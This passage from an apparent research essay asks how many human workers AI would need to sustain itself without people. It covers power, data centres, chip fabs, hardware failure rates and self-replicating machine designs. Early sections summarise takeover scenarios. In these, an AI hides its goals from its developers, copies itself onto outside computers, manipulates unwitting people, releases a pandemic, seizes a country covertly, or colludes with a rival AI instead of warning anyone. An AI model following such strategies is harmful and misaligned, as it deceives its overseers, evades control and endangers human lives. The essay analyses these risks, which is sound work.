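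By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid jobs, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo. The others live on a "citizens' dividend". People therefore lose most of the leverage their labour gave them several years before 2040, when they hand control to AI systems they trust. Until then, they rely on inspection and force. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each could lose them to the other if the deal failed. The estimated chance that governments adopt something like Plan A is 5–20%.

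### Scenarios in which the AI hides

In *AI 2027*, the robot factories are built openly and most people welcome them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, an AI called Sable operates more secretly. It hides its intentions from the company training it, copies itself onto outside computers and obtains money. It has hardly any robots, so it gets people to do things for it, and many of them don't know whom they are helping.

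If Sable killed everyone at this stage, nobody would be left to run the power stations. Instead it causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors short of workers and in need of AI to design their treatments. They respond by building more computers and robots, which is Sable's aim. It gets rid of people only after it has developed technology that can replace human industry. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration. They expect a superintelligence to win but don't claim to know how, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose to a champion without predicting the moves.

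Sable needs human workers for most of the story, but this gives them no control over it because they don't know it exists and so can't strike. The plot therefore depends on secrecy. If the company had caught the first escape, or if governments had traced the copies early enough, people could have switched off the computers while Sable still had no other way to survive.

Another forum essay, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, is for readers who find both superintelligence and nanotechnology far-fetched. It supposes that neither is possible and describes how an AI could still replace humanity by taking over one country, building a robot economy there, and then attacking everyone else.

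The AI takes control of the country through people, perhaps as the secret adviser to a politician who wins an election. Doing this everywhere at once would be difficult because a method that worked in a dictatorship might fail in a democracy. The AI also has to hide behind human leaders, since no other country would welcome a neighbor governed by an AI. Meanwhile, other AIs might take control of countries of their own.

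Robots then build more robots, many of them humanoid because they have to operate machines designed for people. The author thinks chip factories would be the main difficulty and suggests that the work might take about a year. The AI is most vulnerable during this time, since other countries could see what it was building and attack before it finished. It would also still depend on a few data centres and a constant supply of electricity. The author suggests building underground, which would rule out solar power, and admits that hiding the project could be difficult.

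It would probably be much harder than that. The author says the robot economy must grow until it is about as large as the whole world's. A country with 1% of world output would have to grow its economy a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings. To do this in one year, it would have to double its economy about every 55 days. At one doubling a year, roughly the rate Binder expects of a fully automated economy, it would need more than six years. Throughout that time, the country would be importing machinery, digging mines and giving off heat that satellites could detect.

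Visible construction endangers the AI only if people object to it. The AI in the essay has to hide because its neighbours would recognise it as a hostile power. In *AI 2027*, the same kind of construction looks like an economic boom, and the people best placed to stop it own shares in it. An AI that could get people to invite it to build would have little reason to hide its work in tunnels.

The essay also points out that an AI could rule the world without any robots, by making people work for it. It would need its own infrastructure only if it wanted to do without human workers.

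### Control lost while people still do the work

Cotra and Lee discussed people who wear cameras and follow an AI's instructions through earpieces. Kokotajlo expects similar workers, whom he calls "moist robots", at the start of the robot build-out. Companies would pay millions of people to work in the zones, including many who knew nothing about construction, and a superintelligence would watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes.

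AI coaching could weaken workers' leverage long before robots replaced anyone. Skilled workers are hard to replace because it takes years to learn what they know. If an AI could supply that knowledge, almost any healthy adult could take over from a striker. If an AI needed 20 million workers and only 100 million people had the skills, just over 80% of them would have to refuse to leave it short of labour. If coaching let three billion people do the jobs, more than 99% would have to refuse.

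Coaching probably can't go that far. An AI can tell someone through an earpiece which valve to turn, but a good weld takes practice, and so do many of the repairs that keep a chip factory running. People who followed its instructions would also learn a good deal about what they were building, and could deliberately build it badly. AI direction would make unskilled labour much more useful, but would help least in the specialised jobs where a strike would do the most damage.

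An AI could try to keep its workers from understanding what they were part of. One person might rent a warehouse, another install computers in it and a third sign for deliveries, each for an ordinary fee and with no reason to be suspicious. This is easier for a small project than for an industry. Nobody could build a chip factory without the toolmakers, the power company and the local authority knowing about it, so a large project would need a believable owner, such as a company or government that thought it was in charge.

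The owner might also protect the AI. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 already runs OpenBrain's computer security and much of its daily work before the committee votes. Switching it off on a suspicion would mean giving up the company's lead, its best defence against hackers and most of its research. The company would have more to lose as the AI took on more work, and the AI would have every reason to keep the evidence ambiguous. Even if technicians still changed every failed part by hand, their employer would be telling them to keep the machines running.

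### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas survived only if people passed them on. If AI can do these things more cheaply, competition will push each institution to rely on it, and each will have less reason to serve people's interests. The changes also reinforce one another. A company that makes its money with machines can lobby for laws that favour them, and a government that depends on that company's taxes has little reason to refuse.

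Binder similarly argues that rulers have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed citizens' taxes and military service. Rulers who live on oil revenue can ignore their people and often do, and Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". He doesn't think this is inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic dangers.

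None of this requires self-sufficient AI. A government could stop needing the taxes of 95% of its citizens while still needing the other 5% to run its power stations.

In Binder's version, a person may still be in charge of the machines. A president or company director who commanded an automated army and could switch it off would have taken power from everyone else, but humans would not have lost control to AI. Concentrating power this way would make that loss easier, however, because far fewer people would be able to notice a problem and stop the system. Kokotajlo worries that a handful of companies, each running millions of copies of a few AI models, could leave almost every important decision to about ten artificial minds.

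The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is. Pensioners in many countries pay less tax than workers and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. Voting rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped people win them, especially if courts and officials keep enforcing those rights. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that this protection weakens if AI systems also do the work of the courts, the civil service and the police, because the government would then no longer need the cooperation of anyone who could refuse an illegal order.

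### Who could refuse

All these scenarios depend on people cooperating with the change, and they might refuse at many points. Workers would have the most power early on, while the zones still needed builders, drivers and imported machine tools. Dockers who refused to unload those tools in 2028 could delay the first robot factories by months, but by 2030 the zones would make their own tools. The main obstacle to striking is that workers need something to live on. In *AI 2027*, the people who build the zones have already lost their previous jobs to AI, and the zones pay better than any other employer.

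Voters could act without stopping work. The LessWrong reviewer of Plan A expects Americans to demand something like a cap on robots before 2031, mostly to protect jobs, and expects less pressure of this kind on China's government. According to a reader who commented on its announcement, *AI 2040* overlooked a more drastic possibility, that the American government might take over the AI companies. The reader pointed out that the country once banned alcohol. A state takeover would change who controls AI, but it might not slow the build-out, since a government that feared China would have its own reasons to want robots.

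Binder doubts that any ban would last. If one American state kept robots out, the factories would go to another. If the whole country kept them out, China would gain a far larger industrial base. Even if the United States and China both refused robots, they would have to stop every other country from accepting them, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes."

His argument is stronger for robots than for the chips that run them. Many countries could convert a car factory to make robots, but only a few factories in the world can make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or places that depend on one or the other. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the American and Chinese governments could together locate about 98.5% of existing chips. A country that adopted robots without their consent might have trouble getting enough chips to run them.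 The two governments would have to act before that country could make its own chips.

Rival companies might also get in an AI's way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team now thinks several companies are more likely to be close together than one is to lead, as OpenBrain does in the scenario. Their AIs would probably have different goals, and the companies could check one another. But he added that the race might become more reckless, and that a government could crush the other companies by backing a favourite. The AIs might also prefer to cooperate with one another. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese system is the first to understand what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone.

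## The human work that keeps AI running today

Workers at any layer of the AI production stack could strike, but a strike at the power stations might stop the computers within days, while one at a quartz mine might not stop any for years. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said she was "craving" a detailed map of the stack that would show how many people, machines and power plants now sustain AI, and how many of those people could die without affecting it. Employment figures and failure records cover some parts of the stack much better than others.

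### The people inside data centres

A data centre needs few people once it is running. Companies told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor, that a typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. According to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*, Google expects to have 200 permanent jobs at its 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City, or one for every 2.5 megawatts. At that ratio, a hundred such campuses, totalling 50 gigawatts, would have 20,000 permanent workers. Some companies plan to employ more people. Oracle (2026) expects to hire nearly 8,000 across four states once its AI data centres there are operating.

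Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, while facilities engineers maintain the chillers, generators and backup batteries. A data centre without technicians would gradually lose its computers as parts failed, whereas a single cooling fault could shut down a whole hall within minutes if the engineers were gone.

Broader counts are much larger. The Uptime Institute (2020), which advises data-centre operators, forecast that the world would need nearly 2.3 million data-centre staff in 2025. The forecast covered more than 230 kinds of job, from design to operation, in data centres of every kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) reports 501,000 workers in the United States in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016.

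That growth seems to have stalled during the AI boom. FRED's *Hours Worked for Information*, an official American data series, covers data processing and hosting. Hours rose from 752 million in 2021 to 898 million in 2023, but reached only 904 million in 2025. These firms also employ programmers and office staff, so cuts to those jobs may hide the hiring of technicians. Still, the country added a great deal of computing power while hours worked in the industry that runs it barely rose.

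Building a data centre takes far more labour than running one. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, by the American think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of data centre takes about 5 person-years of skilled work to build, and each megawatt of generation another 6. A 500-megawatt campus with its own new power supply would take about 5,500 person-years, or the work of 200 permanent staff for 27 years. An AI could survive without the builders, but to keep multiplying it would eventually need machines to replace them.

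### Why power would probably fail first

Far more people work in electricity than in data centres. Power Peak Digest, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that 22.6 million people work in electricity generation, transmission, distribution and storage. The whole energy sector, including the people who extract and supply fuel, employs 76 million, according to the IEA's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025). The power industry has also come to rely on more people. It added 3.9 million jobs in five years, half of them in solar power, the IEA found.

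If an old estimate from The Straight Dope is right, many coal plants would shut down within a day of losing their control-room staff. Solar and wind farms would not keep the grid running, because most of them disconnect automatically when the lines they feed lose power.

Data centres keep dozens of diesel generators for emergencies but rarely run them for long, according to WHRO (2024), a public broadcaster in Virginia. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of fuel per kilowatt-hour. If Google's Kansas City campus ran entirely on generators at full power, it would burn about 125,000 litres an hour, or four large tanker loads. An AI could make its fuel last longer by switching off most of its chips. At 1% of normal consumption, a two-day supply would last more than six months, and the AI could run the generators in turn to spread the wear. If it already had robots, that might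 keep it running long enough to get them to a power station.

Records from working computers also suggest that shared equipment is the weak point. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed the 1,168 GPUs of Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois, for 855 days. GPU errors caused none of the eight outages that affected the whole system. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which engineers blamed power faults for most of one group of server failures, which the data-centre provider quickly fixed.

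Cooling failures hardly appear in records of interrupted training jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions to a training job at Meta, only two of them due to cooling. But people were maintaining the cooling throughout, so the figure is a poor guide to how long it would last without them. When a cooling plant or substation fails, it also shuts down thousands of working chips, whereas a chip usually fails alone.

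### Chip factories and their suppliers

If everyone who makes new chips stopped work tomorrow, existing chips would run as fast as before. But production of new ones would stop almost at once and would be hard to restart. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut disrupted flash-memory factories at Yokkaichi in Japan for about a month, even with experienced staff there to deal with it.

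Fabs also depend on engineers from the companies that make their tools. ASML, a Dutch company with more than 40,000 employees, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and it keeps service engineers at its customers' fabs. The machines produce their light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and if engineers didn't replace the mirror, the machines would slow down and then stop.

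Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's silicon wafers, and Sumco alone has roughly 10,000 employees. A fab can keep spare wafers for a long time, but photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires, generally lasts less than a year. An AI that stockpiled supplies for its fabs would still have to learn to make some of the chemicals fairly soon.

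Two mining companies around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, together employ only hundreds of people but supply most of the very pure quartz used in crucibles for melting silicon. Hurricane Helene stopped them in September 2024, but they were producing again within weeks, and chipmakers had enough in stock to continue. A permanent closure would be much more serious, though it would take months to affect chip factories and longer to affect data centres.

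About 1.9 million seafarers crew the world's merchant ships, and many more people drive lorries. If they all stopped working, the lack of diesel and spare parts would affect data centres within days. Fabs would keep running until the first essential chemical, gas or replacement part ran out.

### How often the hardware fails

Large AI computers break down often, but most breakdowns don't destroy a chip. Thousands of chips usually work in step to train a large model, and one fault can stop them all. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that connects the chips, assumes that each link between a server and the network lasts five years on average. At that rate, one of 100,000 links would fail about every 26 minutes.

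Actual links seem to be much more reliable than that. The Chinese company Alibaba loses 0.057% of its links a month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 of them would lose one about every 13 hours. But many other things can break. On a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues measured 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, 78% of them from hardware. They expect an interruption every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Since a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, that would leave 44% of the time for training. They changed the software so that unaffected groups of GPUs could keep training, which raised the figure to 80%.

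Software can do much of the work that failures create. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that a restart can fix from those that need a hardware reset, repair or replacement. Restarting was enough for 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and for 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Some of the remaining failures don't need a person either, because a program can order many resets. On Delta, one memory error lasted 17 days because nobody had set up the monitoring that would have prompted a reset.

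Software cannot fix some faults. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and many of those failures needed repairs by the vendor. Other faults are hard to find. At Meta, corrupted calculations caused 37 interruptions, and staff spent several hours to several days investigating each one before tracing them all to seven servers.

A few faulty servers often cause much of the trouble, which would help an AI that had no technicians. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 63 servers with 504 GPUs. They had 17 failures in 55 days, and three servers accounted for more than half of the occasions when operators left a server out of a job. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, found that nobody could reliably predict when a GPU would fail, but that servers could be ranked by risk. The riskiest 5% had 64% of later failures.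 An AI could switch those off and work with the rest if it had spare capacity. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5–20% more hardware than they use to cover failures.

### How many chips would be left

The number of chips that survive without replacements depends on how many failures are permanent. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs for 54 days in 2024 and had 419 unexpected interruptions. Readers at Tom's Hardware posted a breakdown that includes 148 faulty GPUs and 72 faults in their attached memory. If all 220 faults were permanent, about 9% of the GPUs would be lost each year. The actual rate is probably lower, because many of the GPUs would have worked again after a reset.

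If chips fail at a constant yearly rate f, then 100,000 × (1 − f)^t of an initial 100,000 still work after t years. The middle row below uses Meta's 9%, and the other rows use two readings of an older record.

| Yearly failure rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96,000 | 88,500 | 81,500 |
| 9% | 91,000 | 75,400 | 62,400 |
| 30% | 70,000 | 34,300 | 16,800 |

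Both of the other rates come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 2.8 years as the average time to failure of Titan's GPUs and assumes that about 30% of computing hardware is lost each year. *SSH-Net* (2026) reports that 4,220 of 19,319 Titan GPUs, or 22%, failed in either of two major ways over nearly seven years, which is roughly 4% a year. The true rate was somewhat higher, because some of the GPUs were installed late and had less time to fail. But since most of the GPUs never failed, 2.8 years is very unlikely to have been the average life of all of them.

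The table also assumes that each chip is useful by itself, but AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs. If a server needed all eight, then at a 9% annual failure rate only about 47,000 of the original 100,000 chips would be in complete servers after one year, 10,400 after three and 2,300 after five. The real loss would be smaller, because software can usually make some use of an incomplete server. Moving working chips between servers would also recover most of the 75,400 that still worked after three years. This is much simpler than making chips, and a modest number of technicians or capable robots could do it.

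The AI Impacts figure of five to seven years for a GPU's life dates from 2023, and later evidence suggests that many last longer. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke traced a popular claim that they last three years at most to an unnamed Google employee quoted by an investor on social media. As counterevidence, he noted that Google has said it had eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2020. On Titan, more than 95% of GPUs in the coolest position survived three years. Fewer survived higher up, where the air was warmer, so good cooling would make an AI's chips last longer as well as keep them running.

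Companies often retire chips that still work because new ones do more with the same electricity. Six years is becoming a standard lifetime in company accounts, according to SiliconANGLE. An AI that couldn't get new chips would have no reason to throw out working ones, and it could also speed them up with better software. Analysts quoted in Fortune (2025) said better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be gone after a little over seven years, and doubling the speed of the rest would make up for the loss.

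However, newer chips may be less durable than these examples suggest. *Leto* cites a finding that the H100 has uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as its predecessor, the A100. But the H100 has more than twice as much memory in which errors can occur, and many of the errors do no lasting harm.

### Know-how that leaves with the workers

A stock of working chips would give an AI some years to learn chipmaking, but that might not be enough. Lee guesses that if the whole industry vanished, people might take decades to restart the fabs. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in fabs and that people are there largely to deal with what goes wrong. If so, the work people still do is the kind that written instructions help with least.

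TSMC's expansion to Arizona is a milder test of how well such knowledge can be transferred. The company announced a fab there in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. It had also sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training. Production began in late 2024, and a TSMC executive said the proportion of usable chips was slightly higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. The Arizona workforce therefore acquired the know-how within a few years, but it had people who already knew the work to teach it.

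In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found that none of the British laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser had managed it from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, is a real case that comes closer to Lee's thought experiment. Production ended in 1989. When the government wanted more about a decade later, it had kept few records, and most of the people who had made Fogbank had left. Engineers reconstructed the process but couldn't get the material right. After several years they discovered that the original process had depended, without the workers knowing it, on an impurity that modern purification was removing from the ingredients.

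Cotra's first reply to Lee was that companies have a profit motive to train AI on chipmaking. Collier supported this by pointing out that a shortage of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss making more chips at home. Lee agreed that building more fabs would be profitable, but was less sure that replacing the workers would make fabs much more productive. If companies recorded their experts at work, training AI on the recordings would preserve a great deal of knowledge, including knowledge nobody had written down. But an AI that had watched every hour of Fogbank production would not have learned about the impurity from the workers, because they didn't know about it.

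Fogbank is better evidence for Cotra's second reply, that AI could learn by trial and error, because the engineers did solve the problem by experiment. Even if future AIs need far less practice than today's systems, as Cotra expects in Planned Obsolescence, the time each experiment takes could slow them down. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced fab, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips could run about four rounds of experiments a year. But it could test many variations at once, measure unfinished wafers and remember every result, so an estimate of decades seems too pessimistic. Each trial would also use up chemicals, wafers and machine parts, though, and the AI might not yet know how to make more.

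### How many people AI needs

Cotra's guess of tens of millions may be about right, depending on which workers one counts. Electricity workers and data-centre staff alone total about 25 million, before adding anyone from the fabs, mines or ships. But almost all electricity goes to users other than data centres. If data centres used 2% of it and one counted only 2% of electricity workers, the number of electricity workers would fall from 22.6 million to about 450,000.

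The right number for electricity is somewhere between those two. A crew has to repair a fallen power line whether it serves one data centre or a million homes, so an AI that used 2% of the power would need more than 2% of the workers. But it could abandon every line that led only to homes. It is hard to count the workers AI needs at TSMC for the same reason, because TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars. The total is larger if it includes the people who provide food, housing and medical care for those who maintain AI.

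Lee thinks people would still be needed for scattered jobs such as mining, logging, climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. He first put the number of people at tens of millions, then said he did not know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. Some of these jobs would matter less to an AI that had only itself to maintain, since it would not need much timber and crawl spaces mostly lead to people's homes. Mines and long power lines would be harder to do without.

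Collier asked who would bother to automate production of the thousands of obscure components further up the supply chain, where the rewards are smaller than in chipmaking. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on these jobs, much as a single language model took on coding, essays and history questions at about the same time. In that case nobody would have to automate each job separately, and the number of people needed to keep AI running could fall quickly after a long, slow decline. Companies are already testing robots in data centres and chip plants, but mostly on specific tasks.

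### Yamakawa's list of 21 technologies

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) tries to list the abilities that would replace human workers, rather than count the workers. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, asked ChatGPT what AI and robots would need to last without human help, then expanded the answer into 21 technologies. They include self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, resource acquisition, sensing and several kinds of learning.

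Yamakawa then had language models rate how difficult each technology would be on a scale from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (more than a century). The models gave separate ratings for AI with people on hand to help, AI with only remote help, AI working alone on Earth, and AI working alone in space. Three of the five runs used versions of ChatGPT, and two used Google's Gemini.

In four of the runs, every technology was rated harder with less human help. With people helping, many of the technologies might take several decades. Without people on Earth, the estimates were a century or more for many technologies in two of the runs, and several decades to a century for most in the other two. The second Gemini run reversed the order, with most of the technologies rated easiest for AI alone in space, at 2.5, which would mean within a few decades. Yamakawa discussed possible reasons with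 Gemini, such as plentiful sunlight and the absence of regulation, and treated the result as a new insight.

A simpler explanation is that the ratings are unreliable. Gemini gave opposite answers in two similar runs and could probably have produced reasons for either. The agreement among the other four models is also weak evidence, because they were trained on much of the same text. The scale partly determined the dates too, since a model that rated something extremely difficult had to choose a level that Yamakawa had defined as more than a century. Yamakawa warns readers not to trust the predictions too much, though the paper's conclusion still gives more than 100 years for full independence from human support.

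The list is more useful than the ratings, though it is uneven. Five of its items concern ethics or communication, and an AI could run a power station without being able to make ethical judgements. Semiconductor factories, however, share a single item with the rest of manufacturing. Yamakawa also rightly notes that research on learning methods speeds up as computers get faster but experiments with physical materials do not, a difference the ratings leave out. The software on the list might therefore arrive long before the hardware. Self-replication was the only hardware item rated especially difficult in all five runs.

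## Designs for machines that build copies of themselves

Mathematicians and engineers have studied self-replication for more than 70 years. Their designs are good evidence that a set of machines could produce all its own parts. They are much weaker evidence about how large that set would have to be or how fast it could copy itself, because they leave out some of the hardest parts and nobody has built any of them.

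### Von Neumann's constructor

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. A machine needs a description of itself to build a copy, but the description is part of the machine, so a complete one seemed to require a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the same description twice. His machine has a builder, which can make any machine from a supply of parts by following instructions, and a copier, which duplicates instructions without following them. A controller operates both. The machine also has a tape that describes the builder, the copier and the controller, but not the tape itself. The controller first runs the tape through the builder, which produces a new builder, copier and controller. It then runs the tape through the copier and installs the duplicate in the new machine. As *Self-Reference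 in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the new machine can then repeat the cycle. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and separately copy it for the next cell.

Von Neumann proved that patterns can copy themselves on a grid in which each square has 29 possible states. He described the physical version only informally, as a machine in a sea of spare parts that picks up one part at a time and throws back any it doesn't need. This machine doesn't have to make any of its parts. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) gives an extreme example of how much of the work of reproduction this can leave out, in which a robot "reproduces" by plugging a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

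### NASA's lunar factory

NASA's report came from a ten-week study in the summer of 1980. Freitas and Merkle (2004) write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the study's leaders had meant to avoid full self-replication because it was controversial, but NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined in the third week and insisted on it. Four participants, including Freitas, then formed a team to design a factory on the Moon that could copy itself. An earlier working group had estimated that a 100-tonne factory there would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells if it never copied itself, but less than 20 years if it did.

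The design starts with a 100-tonne "seed", very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. Robots pave a disc 120 metres across by melting lunar soil into slabs, and others dig up more soil around its edge. Chemical plants extract metals and other materials. A fabrication section casts and cuts parts, and assembly robots put them together. A computer at the centre directs the work, and a roof of solar cells powers the factory. After a year of setting up, the factory makes 100 tonnes of its own machinery a year, enough for one copy.

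The team chose the one-year copying time as a working assumption rather than calculating it, then estimated what equipment that would take. The estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes and from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, so a 100-tonne seed looked roughly feasible. With one doubling a year, there would be 512 factories after ten years, making 51,200 tonnes a year. NASA's headline figure of about a million tonnes depends on the generous assumption that every new machine starts work on the next copy as soon as it is ready, which raises yearly growth from a factor of 2 to about 2.7.

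The team also did not show that the factory could make all its parts. In an appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, it guessed that the seed would have about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds, which would give the casting robot about 30 seconds to mould each part. Listing every part and showing how to make it would have taken tens of thousands of hours. The team instead argued that four processes, including casting and laser cutting, can make the ordinary components of most machines, such as bolts, shafts and springs.

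Making computer chips requires quite different equipment, for which the appendix allows 7 tonnes and the main report allows 3. One of ASML's newest lithography machines weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed. A lunar factory could run on chips as crude as those of 1980, but an AI that needed advanced chips would have to copy a much heavier factory.

NASA's team concluded that self-copying machines were credible in both theory and engineering. It recommended a programme that would start with a robot assembling another from ready-made sections. In later stages the robots would be given only metal stock, and finally only ores and soil. NASA never funded the programme.

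### Why the last few per cent matter

NASA's team broke closure into three questions: can a factory make every kind of part it needs, can it make enough of each, and can it make them fast enough? Engineers can close a gap by adding a machine, but the factory may not be able to make that machine's parts either. If each missing part adds, on average, half another to the list of missing parts, closing one gap requires making two new kinds of part (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each adds 0.9, the total is ten. If each adds one or more, the list never ends. The list does end somewhere, because people and machines in the world economy already make every kind of machine there is, but the team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

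Studies from around 1980 estimated that space factories could reach 90–96% closure, though these factories were meant to make other products, not copies of themselves. Engineers sometimes call the parts that such a factory can't make "vitamin parts". They include chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

Suppose a one-tonne seed makes 96% of its own mass and imports the other 4%. After ten doublings it has grown to 1,024 tonnes and imported about 41 tonnes, which is 4% of the 1,023 tonnes added. After 20 doublings it has imported about 42,000 tonnes. In general, a seed of mass m with closure c imports m(1 − c)(2ⁿ − 1) over n doublings. Imports remain a small share of the growth, but each doubling requires twice as much imported mass as the one before.

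If the outside supply can't keep doubling, the factory's growth stops being exponential. If suppliers could send only two tonnes of chips and bearings a year, the factory could add only 50 tonnes a year, whether it weighed a thousand tonnes or a million. If they sent nothing, it would stop growing when its stores ran out, then decline as its imported parts failed.

Eliminating the last few per cent also takes the most raw material. NASA's team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get the chemical elements it needed. The factory could reach 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, depending on which of three mixes of materials it used. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the same 84 elements as American industry. Designing around fewer elements therefore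 greatly reduces the soil needed, but advanced chipmaking is hard to simplify because it uses many unusual materials.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose leaving chips until last. Their lunar industry starts with imported machines that can't copy themselves and improves over six generations. It makes 90% of its own electronics in the third generation and all of them in the sixth. This takes about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of cargo. One site could make chips for all the others, so chip factories would not have to multiply as often as robots. But the main version of the plan needs 3D printers several times faster than those on sale at the time. With the slower printers, each generation could take ten years instead of two. Building lithography machines is also one of the hardest steps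 for a self-sufficient AI, but Metzger and colleagues simply assume that robots will do it as easily as people after another couple of decades of progress.

An AI on Earth would have a great advantage over a lunar factory, because the mines, fabs and power stations already exist. But it would still need human work. If people did a fixed 4% of the work, each doubling of the industry would require twice as many workers. According to *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-copying machines, the nineteenth-century novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would probably take good care of us for as long as they needed us to maintain and reproduce them.

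### What robots have copied so far

Laboratories are still roughly at the first stage of NASA's plan. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse began building an assembly machine as a first step towards self-replication but abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked. Taylor and Dorin explain in another chapter, *More Recent Developments*, that Zuse thought such a machine's autonomy depended on how much its surroundings had to supply, including parts, tools, energy and information.

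A robot from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University is still very dependent by Zuse's measure. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot, which is built from identical modules, each with its own battery, motors and microcontroller. A person steers it towards spare modules, which attach to it by magnets. The new modules then fold into a second robot and break away. This worked once with a three-module robot and once with a five-module one. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether a copy can make another copy. The robot assembles modules but makes none of them, so its closure is zero.

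3D printers can make many of the plastic parts for another printer, but people still have to supply motors and chips. Taylor and Dorin wrote around 2020 that no printer could yet produce a complete robot without help. The Japanese company Fanuc has long used robots to assemble robots in a factory that can run unattended for weeks, though the factory still depends on components from elsewhere. The overview *Artificial life* (2021) therefore goes slightly too far when it describes factories where robots build robots as science fiction.

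Lipson's laboratory has also built robots that grow and repair themselves with modules they find or take from other robots. In Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism*, Lipson argues that society can't rely on people to maintain all the robots it will use, so "robots must ultimately learn to take care of themselves." Repair with spare modules would help an AI get through a few years without people, but the AI would still need a source of modules.

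Robots could become able to assemble infrastructure long before they can make all of its parts. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) forecasts that robots in space will install solar arrays, tanks and imported reactors well before they can make the active components. An AI on Earth might likewise have robots that can build a data centre in weeks but still depend on people for every chip inside.

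### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's objections

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed microscopic machines called assemblers, which would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large. The chemist Richard Smalley later calculated that one adding a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of material. Assemblers would first have to make more assemblers. Drexler estimated that an assembler containing a billion atoms, and adding a million atoms a second, could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion assemblers.

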